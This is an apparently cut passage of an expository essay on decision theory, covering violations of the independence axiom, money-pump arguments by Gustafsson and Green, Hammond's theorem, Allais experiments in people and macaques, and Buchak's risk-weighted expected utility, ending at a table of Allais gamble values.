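# Independence axiom violations, risk-weighted decision rules and quantilizers: exploitation and stability

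## The independence axiom and what it means to be exploited

In decision theory, the independence axiom requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Together with three other conditions, independence implies that the agent maximizes expected utility. That is, a utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

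Many people break the axiom when they choose between the gambles that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule, risk-weighted expected utility, that breaks it on purpose. Quantilizers, which are agents that pick at random from the better part of a reference distribution of actions, break it on one reading. Critics mainly worry that somebody might be able to make such agents pay and get nothing in return, and that the agents might not last, because they, their successors or their competitors would turn into plain expected utility maximizers.

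### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery (writers also say gamble or prospect) is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The standard theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book of 1944, puts four axioms on preferences between lotteries. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them. Transitivity means that its comparisons line up in a single order. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it settles the matter. The fourth axiom, independence, requires the following of any lotteries X, Y and Z and any probability p above zero:

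pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z whenever X ≻ Y.

Here X ≻ Y means the agent prefers X to Y, and pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Under the axiom, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to one between coffee and water. The usual reason is that the person never gets the water together with the tea or the coffee, so it cannot go better with one than with the other.

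Independence is what makes preferences linear in probabilities. Take the best and the worst outcome in play, b and w. By continuity, for each outcome x there is some probability u(x) at which the agent is indifferent between x for sure and a gamble that yields b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. By independence, in its version for indifference, swapping every outcome in a lottery for its matching gamble leaves the agent's ranking of the whole lottery unchanged. A lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ thus turns into a single gamble between b and w, and the chance of b in it is

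p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of b, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. The proof also multiplies probabilities across two stages, which treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery. The textbook chapter *Risk* lists this assumption as a fifth axiom, called reduction, while other authors build it into the definition of a lottery.

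Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a simple example of preferences that violate the axiom. Someone prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because either choice might leave them with nothing and $3 million is the better prize. Each option in the second pair is the matching option in the first pair with probability p = 2/3, and nothing otherwise. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of $1 million is 1, the first preference requires the utility of $3 million to be below 2, but the second requires it to be above 2.

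Ordinary risk aversion causes no such conflict. In an example using numbers from *Risk*, an agent takes £100 for sure over a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble pays £200 on average. Suppose the agent's utility is 0 for £0, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000. The gamble then has an average utility of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than the sure £100. A utility function like this, in which each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, is called concave. Any agent that maximizes average utility satisfies independence. Economists treat risk aversion as nothing more than concavity. According to the chapter, this is odd, since someone could value every pound equally and still avoid risk.

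Some choices only appear to violate independence. The same chapter retells an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. If the only outcomes are that Abbie gets the treat or that Ben does, no utility function ranks the toss above both. But the mother cares about fairness, and the conflict disappears once the outcomes include whether the child won the treat in a fair toss. However, someone who can redescribe outcomes freely can explain away any violation, as the LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom* objects. Gustafsson therefore limits redescription by counting two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them.

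### Decision trees and money pumps

A decision tree shows the choices and chance events in a problem in the order they occur. By convention, squares mark choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and circles mark chance nodes, where a random event determines the branch. Every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies a branch for each choice node that the agent might reach. Each plan amounts to a lottery over outcomes, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of following it.

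A money pump is a decision problem in which an agent that knows the problem in advance pays for something it could have kept for free. The payment need not be money. It can be any change that leaves the agent certainly worse off in some respect it cares about and otherwise the same. The agent must know the problem in advance because an exploiter who wins only by knowing more than the victim has shown little about the victim's preferences. In the classic story, which Gustafsson sets in a dean's office, a professor prefers contract C to contract A, B to C, and A to B. He starts with A, pays $20 for each of three swaps, and ends up with A again, $60 poorer. But a professor who knew all the offers beforehand would accept the first swap, refuse the second and keep C. To exploit a professor with foresight, the dean has to arrange the offers so that the professor pays at the start to avoid the swaps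 he knows he would otherwise make.

Gustafsson treats exploitation, in which an agent pays for nothing, as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a sure gain, because even expected utility maximizers can miss one. For example, an agent may be offered an endless series of ever larger payments, with a penalty for accepting them all. Wherever the agent stops, it could have had more by stopping later.

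### Three ways of choosing on one tree

The person with the $1 million and $3 million preferences faces a decision tree with the structure of Gustafsson's money pump against violators of independence. They hold a ticket that pays nothing with probability 1/3 and yields a coin flip for $3 million with probability 2/3. Before the draw, they may pay $100 to seal the ticket, after which nobody will offer them anything more. If they decline and the draw yields the coin flip, they reach a second choice node, where they may swap the flip for a sure $1 million at no charge.

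The agent ranks three plans. Its first choice is to decline the seal and keep the coin flip, which gives it a one-in-three chance of $3 million for free. Its second choice is to pay $100 for the seal, which gives it the same lottery less the fee. Its last choice is to decline the seal and swap, which gives it a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second plan still beats the third because the agent's preference for the chance at the bigger prize is strong enough to outweigh $100.

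A naive chooser picks the plan it ranks highest and ignores the chance that it will later change its mind, so it declines the seal. If the ticket survives, it compares a coin flip for $3 million with a sure $1 million, prefers the sure million, and swaps, thereby carrying out the plan it ranked last.

A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It uses backward induction, working out the choice at the last node first and treating that choice as settled when considering the node before. Because it foresees the swap, it sees only two options at the start, the sealed ticket and the two-in-three chance of $1 million. It pays the $100 and, whatever the draw brings, ends up $100 poorer than if it had declined and kept the ticket.

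A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it. It declines the seal, reaches the second node, and keeps the coin flip, even though it would prefer the million if it considered only what lies ahead. It therefore loses nothing. Whether an agent can rationally choose this way is disputed, and Gustafsson thinks it can't.

The naive chooser paid nobody on this tree, but a small change to the tree lets an exploiter take its money. Suppose it starts with the two-in-three chance of $1 million. Before the draw, the exploiter charges $100 to swap this for the ticket with the coin flip. After the draw, if the ticket survives, the exploiter offers to swap it back for the sure million for another $100. The naive chooser knows about both offers in advance and plans to accept only the first, but when the second comes, it accepts that too. It ends up $200 poorer than if it had refused everything,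 or $100 poorer if the ticket doesn't survive. A sophisticated chooser would foresee the second trade and refuse the first.

A naive chooser reaches a certain loss through a series of trades that each look good at the time, while a sophisticated chooser reaches it by paying to restrict its own later choices. *On The Independence Axiom* at first said that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never abandon a plan halfway. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that they still pay for what they could have kept for free, which is enough to meet the definition, and the author added a correction. Thornley was right, and the loss can be large even with foresight. For circular preferences like the professor's, Gustafsson builds a longer decision tree on which an agent that reasons by backward induction pays over $1 million at the first node for something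 it could have kept for free. He assumes only that adding the same small sum, such as a penny, to every option doesn't change the agent's preferences.

An agent that chooses at random can suffer another kind of loss, on average and without any trap, and this is the kind to look for in a quantilizer. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between $10 and $9, it gives up 50 cents on average, though it may lose nothing on any one occasion. Its preferences may be perfectly consistent, because the loss comes from how it chooses. According to a calculation in *Risk*, the share of tails in 1,000 fair tosses falls between 45% and 55% with probability 0.999, so after 1,000 such choices the agent will almost surely have $450 to $550 less than if it had always taken the $10.

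### Hammond's theorem

An expected utility maximizer avoids these planning problems because its choices at later nodes match those it planned at the start (Sarin and Wakker 1998). In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved something close to the converse, that an agent must satisfy independence if it meets two conditions, dynamic consistency and separability, in every finite decision tree. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan one judged best earlier. Separability means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. Decision theorists often call separability "consequentialism", which has nothing to do with the moral theory of the same name.

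The core of the proof can be shown on a decision tree with one chance node and one choice node. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. It reaches a choice between X and Y with probability p, and otherwise it gets Z.

1. By separability, Z no longer matters once the agent reaches the choice, so it takes X.
2. By dynamic consistency, the plan to take X must also be the one it judged best at the start.
3. By reduction, the plan to take X is the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z, and the plan to take Y is pY + (1 − p)Z.

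So the agent prefers the first mixture to the second. The argument holds for any Z and any p, which gives the independence axiom. Hammond later restates the argument in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* and adds that if behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximizes expected utility. He does not think the result really justifies maximization, but he thinks it obliges defenders of other theories to explain how their agents would choose in trees.

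They have three ways to answer, one for each step. Naive and sophisticated choosers keep separability and give up dynamic consistency. A defender of sophisticated choice can say that the better plan was never available, since the agent knew it would not follow through. Resolute choosers keep dynamic consistency and give up separability. So does Machina, who holds that a risk the agent ran in the past still bears on what it should prefer now. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his complaint that the inconsistency argument assumes a dynamic version of the condition his agents reject.

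The remaining option is to give up reduction, which *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* identifies as a common assumption in the literature on dynamic consistency. The economist David Dillenberger studies agents that drop this assumption and evaluate a lottery stage by stage. They can value the same final probabilities differently depending on whether the uncertainty resolves at once or gradually. There is some evidence that people do this too, since they are more risk averse in experiments when a risk resolves gradually.

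In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), the philosopher Johanna Thoma doubts that there is any reason to accept both of Hammond's conditions together. (She uses "separability" for independence-like conditions on preferences themselves.) If an agent's ends at each moment are the lotteries still open to it, it should look only forward and may drop an old plan. If its ends are the lotteries as they stood at the outset, it should keep to the plan and may look back. Neither view of its ends supports both conditions, which seems a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency taken alone. Thoma thinks the charge of a sure loss is more promising, but she argues that it succeeds only if the agent's ends lie in outcomes and not in lotteries, in which case the agent may rationally stick to its plan and lose nothing.

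### Exploitation and drift

A money pump needs somebody to set it up, and most agents may never meet such a person. Gustafsson does not think this makes exploitable preferences any less irrational, because if preferences force an agent into an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. But it matters a good deal for predicting what will happen to an agent, since one that is exploitable in principle may never lose any money.

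Drift is a change in the agent, or in the population of agents, toward expected utility maximization. An agent might rewrite its own preferences or build a successor that maximizes, or maximizers might outgrow it. None of this requires anyone to exploit the agent. *On The Independence Axiom* recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2009 argument that an agent that rejects independence, but faces many unrelated gambles of limited spread, should increasingly treat them as if only their averages mattered. That would bring its behaviour close to expected utility maximization.

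Exploitation can also cause drift. An agent that keeps losing $100 has a reason to change, and if it escapes the money pump by giving up the preferences that cost it the money, then in Gustafsson's view it has conceded the argument. But a reason to change is not always a reason to become an expected utility maximizer. The sophisticated chooser with the ticket pays to secure the one-in-three chance of $3 million, which its non-maximizing preferences favour. If it could change itself instead of paying, it would have reason to become resolute and keep those preferences. It would then fail the test of reflective stability, which requires an agent to build or become only agents that choose as it does, and it would be no closer to maximizing expected utility.

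## The Allais chooser in a sequence of choices

Allais's original example uses four gambles. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later writers usually turn into $1 million and $5 million. Suppose somebody draws one ticket from a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 (1%) | Tickets 2–11 (10%) | Tickets 12–100 (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
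| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they would rather have a sure million than run even a 1% risk of getting nothing. Many of them also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. They will probably get nothing either way, but a 10% chance of winning seems nearly as good as an 11% chance, and the prize in Gamble 4 is five times bigger.

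No utility function produces both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0. The first preference requires

u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M),

which simplifies to 0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M). The second preference requires 0.10 u($5M) > 0.11 u($1M). These contradict each other however much or little the extra millions are worth to the person, so ordinary risk aversion can't explain the pattern.

Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million in the first two gambles and nothing in the last two. So the gambles in each pair differ only in the first eleven tickets, which give either a sure $1 million (the safe prize) or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million (the risky prize). Under independence, what the other 89 tickets pay can't affect the choice. But Allais choosers take the safe prize when those tickets pay $1 million and the risky prize when they pay nothing.

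### Regret as part of the outcome

One reply is that the gambles involve more than money. Someone who gets nothing from Gamble 2 has thrown away a sure million, while someone who gets nothing from Gamble 4 can tell themselves that they would probably have got nothing anyway. Several readers gave this reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Allais Paradox*, which uses a sure $24,000 and a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000. One didn't want to explain to other people how they had lost $24,000 on a gamble.

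If "nothing, after passing up a sure million" has a utility of −s instead of 0, the first preference requires only that 0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) − 0.01s, which is true if s is large enough. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.2, s has to be more than 1, so the regret has to lower utility by more than winning $1 million raises it.

However, this reply has the redescription problem from the previous section. If any feeling can count as part of the outcome, the axiom rules out nothing. The axiom also has to cover every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that yield "nothing, after passing up a sure million" when nobody offered a sure million, and it's hard to say what such a lottery would be. Other readers of the post suggested a bonus for certainty instead. A sceptical reader asked whether the bonus would still apply at a probability of 99.9%, and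 how it would shrink below that.

Gustafsson's rule counts only differences that a rational person may care about, so it would probably exclude regret over the sure million. He argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a rational person may not care whether they could have kept something for free. But a defender of Allais can fairly answer that this claim is the point in dispute.

### The coin toss and the missing dollar

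Yudkowsky's post also describes a money pump in which the player pays a penny to switch to the gamble on $27,000 before a die roll, and another penny to switch back if the game continues. As a commenter pointed out, a player with foresight would not pay the first penny, so this pump, like the two $100 trades in the previous section, only works on naive choosers.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives an argument that foresight doesn't block. It starts with the toss of a fair coin:

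- On heads, the agent chooses between Gamble 1 with $1 taken off the prize and Gamble 2 in full.
- On tails, the agent chooses between Gamble 4 with $1 taken off every prize (so that a losing ticket costs $1) and Gamble 3 in full.

An Allais chooser that would pay more than $1 for its preferred gamble in each pair takes the reduced Gamble 1 on heads and the reduced Gamble 4 on tails. Before the toss, this plan offers a 5% chance of $4,999,999, a 50% chance of $999,999 and a 45% chance of losing $1. Taking Gamble 2 on heads and Gamble 3 on tails would instead offer a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The agent's plan has the same probabilities, but every payoff is $1 lower. Foresight doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to decide before the toss.

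Gustafsson adds a choice before the toss, between facing the tree and taking the worse plan's lottery. The Allais chooser ends up with the worse lottery whichever it picks. This answers the possible objection that it is unfair to blame the agent for its plan at a point where it has no choice to make.

The argument has four premises:

- **Continuity of strict preference.** If an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y.
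- **Dominance.** If each outcome of one lottery can be paired with a better and equally probable outcome of another, the agent prefers the other.
- **Prospect guidance.** At every point in a tree, the agent does not follow a plan if it prefers the lottery it would get from another available plan. A plan is available if the agent can follow it intentionally.
- **Preferential invulnerability.** Rational preferences never force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, in any possible situation.

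A defender of Allais preferences can't easily deny the first two, continuity and dominance. Without continuity, the agent wouldn't pay even a penny to get the option they prefer, but surely most people who prefer a sure million to Gamble 2 would also prefer a sure $999,999 to it. Buchak accepts a stronger principle than dominance, and none of the individual Allais choices violates dominance.

Prospect guidance is the weak point of the argument. Before the toss, it rules out the plan that pays a dollar less, and after the toss, it rules out every alternative. It combines Hammond's two conditions, dynamic consistency and separability. A resolute chooser can accept it before the toss and reject it afterwards. A sophisticated chooser usually replies that the better plan was never available. The definition of an available plan is meant to block this reply by counting any plan the agent can carry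 out, even if it won't do so.

The defender could also reject preferential invulnerability and say that an unlucky situation can trap an agent whose preferences are good. Expected utility maximizers can get trapped too when they have infinitely many options, so Gustafsson suggests restricting the premises to finite cases. A defender may then ask for another exception, but it is harder to justify one for an agent that goes wrong after one coin toss and one choice between two gambles.

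Even if all four premises are true, the argument only rules out the Allais pattern and doesn't establish expected utility theory. Gustafsson shows this with an invented rule in which every outcome is good, neutral or cancelling. The value of a lottery is its probability of a good outcome minus its probability of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. This rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and it never produces the Allais pattern. But it violates independence, because it ranks a good outcome above a neutral one but ranks them equally when each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome. Both mixtures have value zero.

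To exclude such ties, Gustafsson also needs completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with C. If A is made very slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers it to B, the agent will now prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with the worsened A. Adding C therefore reverses the agent's preference. A simpler tree, with one chance node and one choice node, shows that such a reversal conflicts with prospect guidance.

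### Paying to be left alone

The coin-toss argument compares outcomes with the same probability rather than outcomes on the same ticket. If the coin lands heads and ticket 1 comes up, the Allais chooser gets $999,999, while the supposedly better plan would have paid nothing. So it isn't obvious that the chooser has paid for something it could have kept for free.

The money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* removes this doubt. In a version with dollar amounts filled in, the agent owns a package that will pay out as Gamble 2 if a coin lands heads and as Gamble 3 if it lands tails. Before the toss, a dealer offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, the dealer will come back after the toss and offer Gamble 1 less $2 in exchange for Gamble 2 on heads, or Gamble 4 less $2 in exchange for Gamble 3 on tails.

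An Allais chooser would accept either swap. It foresees this, so it expects that refusing the first offer would give it a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with $2 off every prize. Paying the dealer to go away gives it the same chances with only $1 off, so it pays. But it could have kept its package for free by refusing every offer, so paying leaves it $1 poorer whichever way the coin lands and whichever ticket comes up. The dealer can charge more than $1, up to just below the price at which the chooser would stop accepting one of the later swaps.

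Unlike many arguments from backward induction, this one doesn't rely on the hard-to-defend assumption that an agent would go on choosing rationally after making a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The agent would then reach the later swap without having made any mistake, so it would still follow its preferences and take the swap. But an agent that foresees this prefers to pay the $1, so refusing wasn't rational after all.

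Whether the simpler pump with the sealed ticket from the previous section also works depends on whether the agent prefers the safe prize or the risky prize when there are no other tickets. The Allais pattern doesn't determine this preference. If the agent prefers the safe prize, the pump starts from Gamble 4, and the agent pays to prevent an offer that would lead it to turn Gamble 4 into Gamble 3.

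If the agent prefers the risky prize, the simpler pump can start from a sure $1 million. The exploiter says it will offer the agent the risky prize in exchange for its million if one of the first eleven tickets comes up. The agent knows that it would accept, which would turn its sure million into Gamble 2. Before the draw, it prefers the sure million to Gamble 2, so it pays $1 to prevent the offer. If the agent is indifferent between the two prizes, neither version works directly, and the exploiter has to use the coin toss.

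A sophisticated agent can object that paying was sensible because it couldn't make its later self refuse. Gustafsson agrees in his book that the payment seems rational given the preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent couldn't rely on itself. A defender of the preferences has to say either that an agent may reasonably pay for protection against itself, or that it should have kept to its plan.

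### Green's dealer

An earlier paper by the economist Jerry Green, *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (1987), shows how much depends on what the agent has at the start. Green imagines a dealer who knows the agent's preferences. The dealer can split a gamble into stages, let the agent watch each stage resolve, and offer to replace whatever risk remains. The agent chooses myopically, which means that it accepts any replacement it likes at least as much as what it holds, without thinking about later offers.

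The dealer can never guarantee a profit from an agent that satisfies independence, but he can from any agent that violates it, provided that the agent starts with a suitable gamble and the dealer can observe how it turns out. Suppose the agent is indifferent between lotteries F and G, but prefers G mixed with H to F mixed with H.

1. The agent starts with the mixture of F and H.
2. The dealer replaces it with the mixture of G and H, less a small fee, and the agent accepts.
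3. If the first stage yields G, the dealer offers F in its place, again less a small fee. The agent accepts, because G has lost its fee too.

The agent is now back where it started, except for the fee. If the dealer can't observe how the agent's original gamble turns out, he can only leave the agent with a worse distribution of money, not with less money in every case. He would then have to repeat the trick on many people to be sure of a profit.

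An agent that starts with a fixed sum of money is safer. Green proves that the dealer can exploit it only if its preferences are not quasi-convex, meaning that it sometimes prefers a mixture of two lotteries to either lottery alone. Suppose the agent has $100 and values a coin toss between two lotteries at $100, but each lottery alone at $95. The dealer sells it the toss for $100, tosses the coin, and then pays $95 for whichever lottery comes up, so the agent loses $5 however the coin lands.

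Allais choosers can have quasi-convex preferences, such as those Buchak's rule produces when its risk function is r(p) = p². If such an agent starts with a fixed sum, Green's dealer can't take a sure profit from it. This protection depends on the agent being myopic. In the pump that starts from a sure $1 million, an agent with foresight pays $1 to prevent the later offer. A myopic agent pays nothing beforehand, accepts the risky prize if someone offers it, and may end up with $5 million.

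Green also writes that if people learned their preferences from experience, experience would discourage the exploitable ones, which would presumably disappear eventually. This assumes that there are dealers to exploit the agent and that the agent starts out with gambles that make this exploitation possible.

Quasi-convexity has another consequence for drift, which we can see in the coin-toss tree if we ignore the missing dollars and assume that the agent can commit to a plan before the toss. Taking the safe side both times (Gambles 1 and 3) gives it a 55.5% chance of $1 million. Taking the risky side both times (Gambles 2 and 4) gives it a 10% chance of $5 million and a 44.5% chance of $1 million. An expected utility maximizer might choose either plan. The other two plans both give a 5% chance of $5 million and a 50% chance of $1 million, which is the average of the first two. An agent with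 quasi-convex preferences never prefers an average of two options to both of them. So one of the first two plans is at least as good as any other, and the Allais chooser can commit to it. It would then behave like an expected utility maximizer in this tree, though it would still make the Allais choices if offered the gambles one pair at a time.

### Exploiting aversion to ambiguity

Some people violate expected utility theory because they don't know the probabilities. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and the same goes for black. Decision theorists call this ambiguity aversion. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) gives a two-part construction for exploiting such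 people.

The first part finds a preference that the agent knows it will abandon. Suppose somebody draws a ball from each urn and is about to announce whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on red from the known urn and a bet on red from the unknown urn pay exactly the same, so the agent becomes indifferent between them. The same is true of the two bets on black. If the colours differ, there are two possibilities:

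- The agent no longer prefers the known urn for a bet on red. Then its preference about red disappears whatever it hears.
- The agent still prefers the known urn for a bet on red. But when the colours differ, red from the known urn means black from the unknown one, and the reverse. So the agent now prefers the unknown urn for a bet on black, and its preference about black disappears or reverses whatever it hears.

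In either case, the agent prefers some bet X to another bet Y now, but will like Y at least as much as X after the announcement, whatever is announced. Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that after learning something, the agent ignores what the bets would have paid in the cases it can now rule out.

The second part takes the money. The agent holds X less $1. Before the announcement it may pay another $1 to end the game. Otherwise it hears the announcement and may then exchange its bet for Y. It would make the exchange, since Y is by then at least as good as X and so better than X less $1. If it prefers X less $2 to Y at the start, it pays the extra dollar, although it could have kept X less $1 for free. (The exploiter can use smaller payments if the preference is weak.)

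As in the pump for Allais choosers, the proof requires the agent to choose rationally only at points it can reach without a mistake. An appendix covers agents that lack foresight. These agents start with a version of Y, pay to exchange it for X, then pay again after the announcement to get back to Y.

Allais choosers know the probabilities, so the first part of the construction doesn't work against them. An agent that cares only about probabilities and prizes prefers a bet on one event to the same bet on another only when the first event is more probable. It then also prefers betting against the second event to betting against the first, so it can't prefer the known urn for both red and black.

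The second part does apply to them, because the coin toss produces the kind of preference it requires. Let X be the package that pays Gamble 2 on heads and Gamble 3 on tails. Let Y be the opposite package, Gamble 1 on heads and Gamble 4 on tails, with $3 off every prize. Before the toss, Y offers the same chances of the same prizes as X, less $3, so the agent prefers X. After heads, it prefers Gamble 1 less $3 to Gamble 2. After tails, it prefers Gamble 4 less $3 to Gamble 3. So the agent knows that it will prefer Y however the coin lands, and the pump works on it as it does on the person with the urns.

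For an Allais chooser with foresight, this pump is almost the same as the one in Gustafsson's book, and a resolute agent escapes both in the same way. The version for agents without foresight adds something. A naive Allais chooser that starts with the opposite package less $2 will trade it for X less $1 before the toss, and trade that for Y afterwards. It ends up with what it started with, minus $1.

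Elga and Gustafsson note that to call these preferences irrational because agents who have them can be exploited, one would also need to show that agents without them are safe from exploitation. Green's theorem partly shows this for agents that satisfy the independence axiom, at least when they take each offer on its own.

### What people and monkeys do

People show the Allais pattern less reliably than textbooks suggest. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) cite some studies in which a sizeable share of subjects follow expected utility theory, and others in which violations go in conflicting directions. One commenter on *The Allais Paradox* looked up an analysis of many such experiments. By the commenter's reading, the most popular pair of choices in 43% of them was the riskier gamble both times, which satisfies independence, and the sure prize was less popular when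 the stakes were small. That figure is second-hand, but Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko also call the pattern fragile in a 2022 review, where they found it mainly in experiments with large hypothetical prizes.

Most experiments with people ask about a few gambles, once each. If someone's choices vary from one occasion to the next, such an experiment can't distinguish a real violation from a change of mood. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues avoided this problem by testing three male rhesus macaques over several months. After more than 10,000 training trials, each monkey used a joystick to choose between two gambles, and the computer paid out the chosen one in juice or water. The possible rewards were 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml. In thousands of trials, the monkeys chose between a sure 0.25 ml and a gamble, and between altered versions of these two options. Some alterations followed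 Allais's four gambles, and others scaled down the chances of winning, as in the example with $1 million and $3 million.

The monkeys reversed their preference in only 8% of the tests, meaning that they chose the safer option significantly more than half the time in one pair and the riskier option significantly more than half the time in the other. But their preferences shifted significantly in 46% of the tests. The measure of this shift equals half the difference between how often the monkey took the safer option in the first pair and in the second. A monkey that took the safer option 80% of the time and then 60% would have shifted without reversing.

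The money pumps require a preference reversal. An agent whose rate of choosing the safer option falls from 80% to 60% still prefers that option both times, so an exploiter can't rely on it to trade back and forth. An exploiter might still profit from it on average, as from any agent that chooses partly at random. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' long experience may explain why they reversed so rarely. If so, practice would bring behaviour closer to independence even without exploitation, but three animals are too few to settle that, and the study has no comparison with inexperienced monkeys. A model that weights probabilities unevenly still predicted the monkeys' choices better than expected utility did, so they hadn't become expected utility maximizers.

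In some theories of this kind of weighting, including Buchak's, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes, from worst to best. In others, it depends only on the outcome's probability. In *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) tested which kind people use, in an online experiment with 697 people and seven versions. Each person saw a lottery with three prizes, which had probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. In the basic version, the experimenters raised the $24 prize by $5 and asked how much they could take off the $18 prize before the change stopped being worthwhile. They then varied the remaining prize so that it was the best, the middle or the worst of the three.

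If people weighted outcomes by rank, the answer should have jumped when the remaining prize changed rank, but it hardly moved. Scaled to a $5 increase, the average answers over all seven versions were $4.39, $4.34 and $4.47. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people weight probabilities unevenly but without regard to rank. Such an agent can violate dominance, a principle that Gustafsson assumes defenders of Allais also accept. So people who make the Allais choices may not be following any rule those defenders would accept, and an exploiter might not need a sequence of choices to take their money.

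Whether Allais choosers lose money in a sequence depends on what they do when a gamble comes in stages. In 1998 Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden gave groups of people different versions of one problem. Some had to choose before an initial risk was resolved, and others chose only after surviving it. The final options were the same, but the two groups chose differently. A money pump depends on this kind of gap between plans and later choices, though comparing groups can't show that any one person would change their mind.

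In 2009 John Hey and Gianna Lotito tried to classify people by observing their decisions in trees and how much they were willing to pay to face them. They classified most subjects as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated. In 2011 Hey and Luca Panaccione used a different task and found that most subjects were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive. The proportions evidently depend a good deal on the task, and so does the share of people who would lose money to the dealers above, since only resolute people are safe from all of them.

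## The risk-weighted expected utility maximizer

An Allais chooser with foresight will pay to avoid some later choices, but the Allais preferences alone don't determine how much. That depends on a rule that gives every gamble a value, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU). Buchak defends REU as rational, so its critics have looked hard for ways to make people who follow it lose money.

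### Buchak's formula

Take a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. We can write its expected utility as the utility of the worst outcome plus every further gain in utility, each multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far:

EU = u(x₁) + P₂[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + Pₙ[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Buchak's formula is the same except that it first applies a risk function r to each probability:

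REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The risk function rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the agent maximizes expected utility. If r is convex, the agent avoids risk. For example, with r(p) = p², a 50% chance of a gain counts for only 25% of the gain. An agent with this risk function values a gamble at the average utility of the worse result from two independent plays, because the chance that both plays reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.

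The economist John Quiggin had proposed the same formula in 1982 to describe how people choose. Buchak claims that people may rationally choose this way. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak writes that preferences depend on how much someone values each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how much they care about what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones. Standard theory leaves out the third factor.

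*Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed's review of Buchak's book of the same name, shows the effect with a coin toss for $1. Suppose r(p) = p² and each dollar is worth the same to the agent. The toss is then worth −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents to avoid a fair bet. To accept the bet, the agent would need the possible loss to be 67 cents smaller or the possible win to be $2 larger.

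Another agent has the same risk function, and its utility is the square root of its money in millions, so $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million about 2.236. The table gives the REU and the expected utility of each of the four Allais gambles under this utility function.

| | REU calculation | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.236 | 0.9925 | 1.1136 |
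| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.1100 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 2.236 | 0.0224 | 0.2236 |

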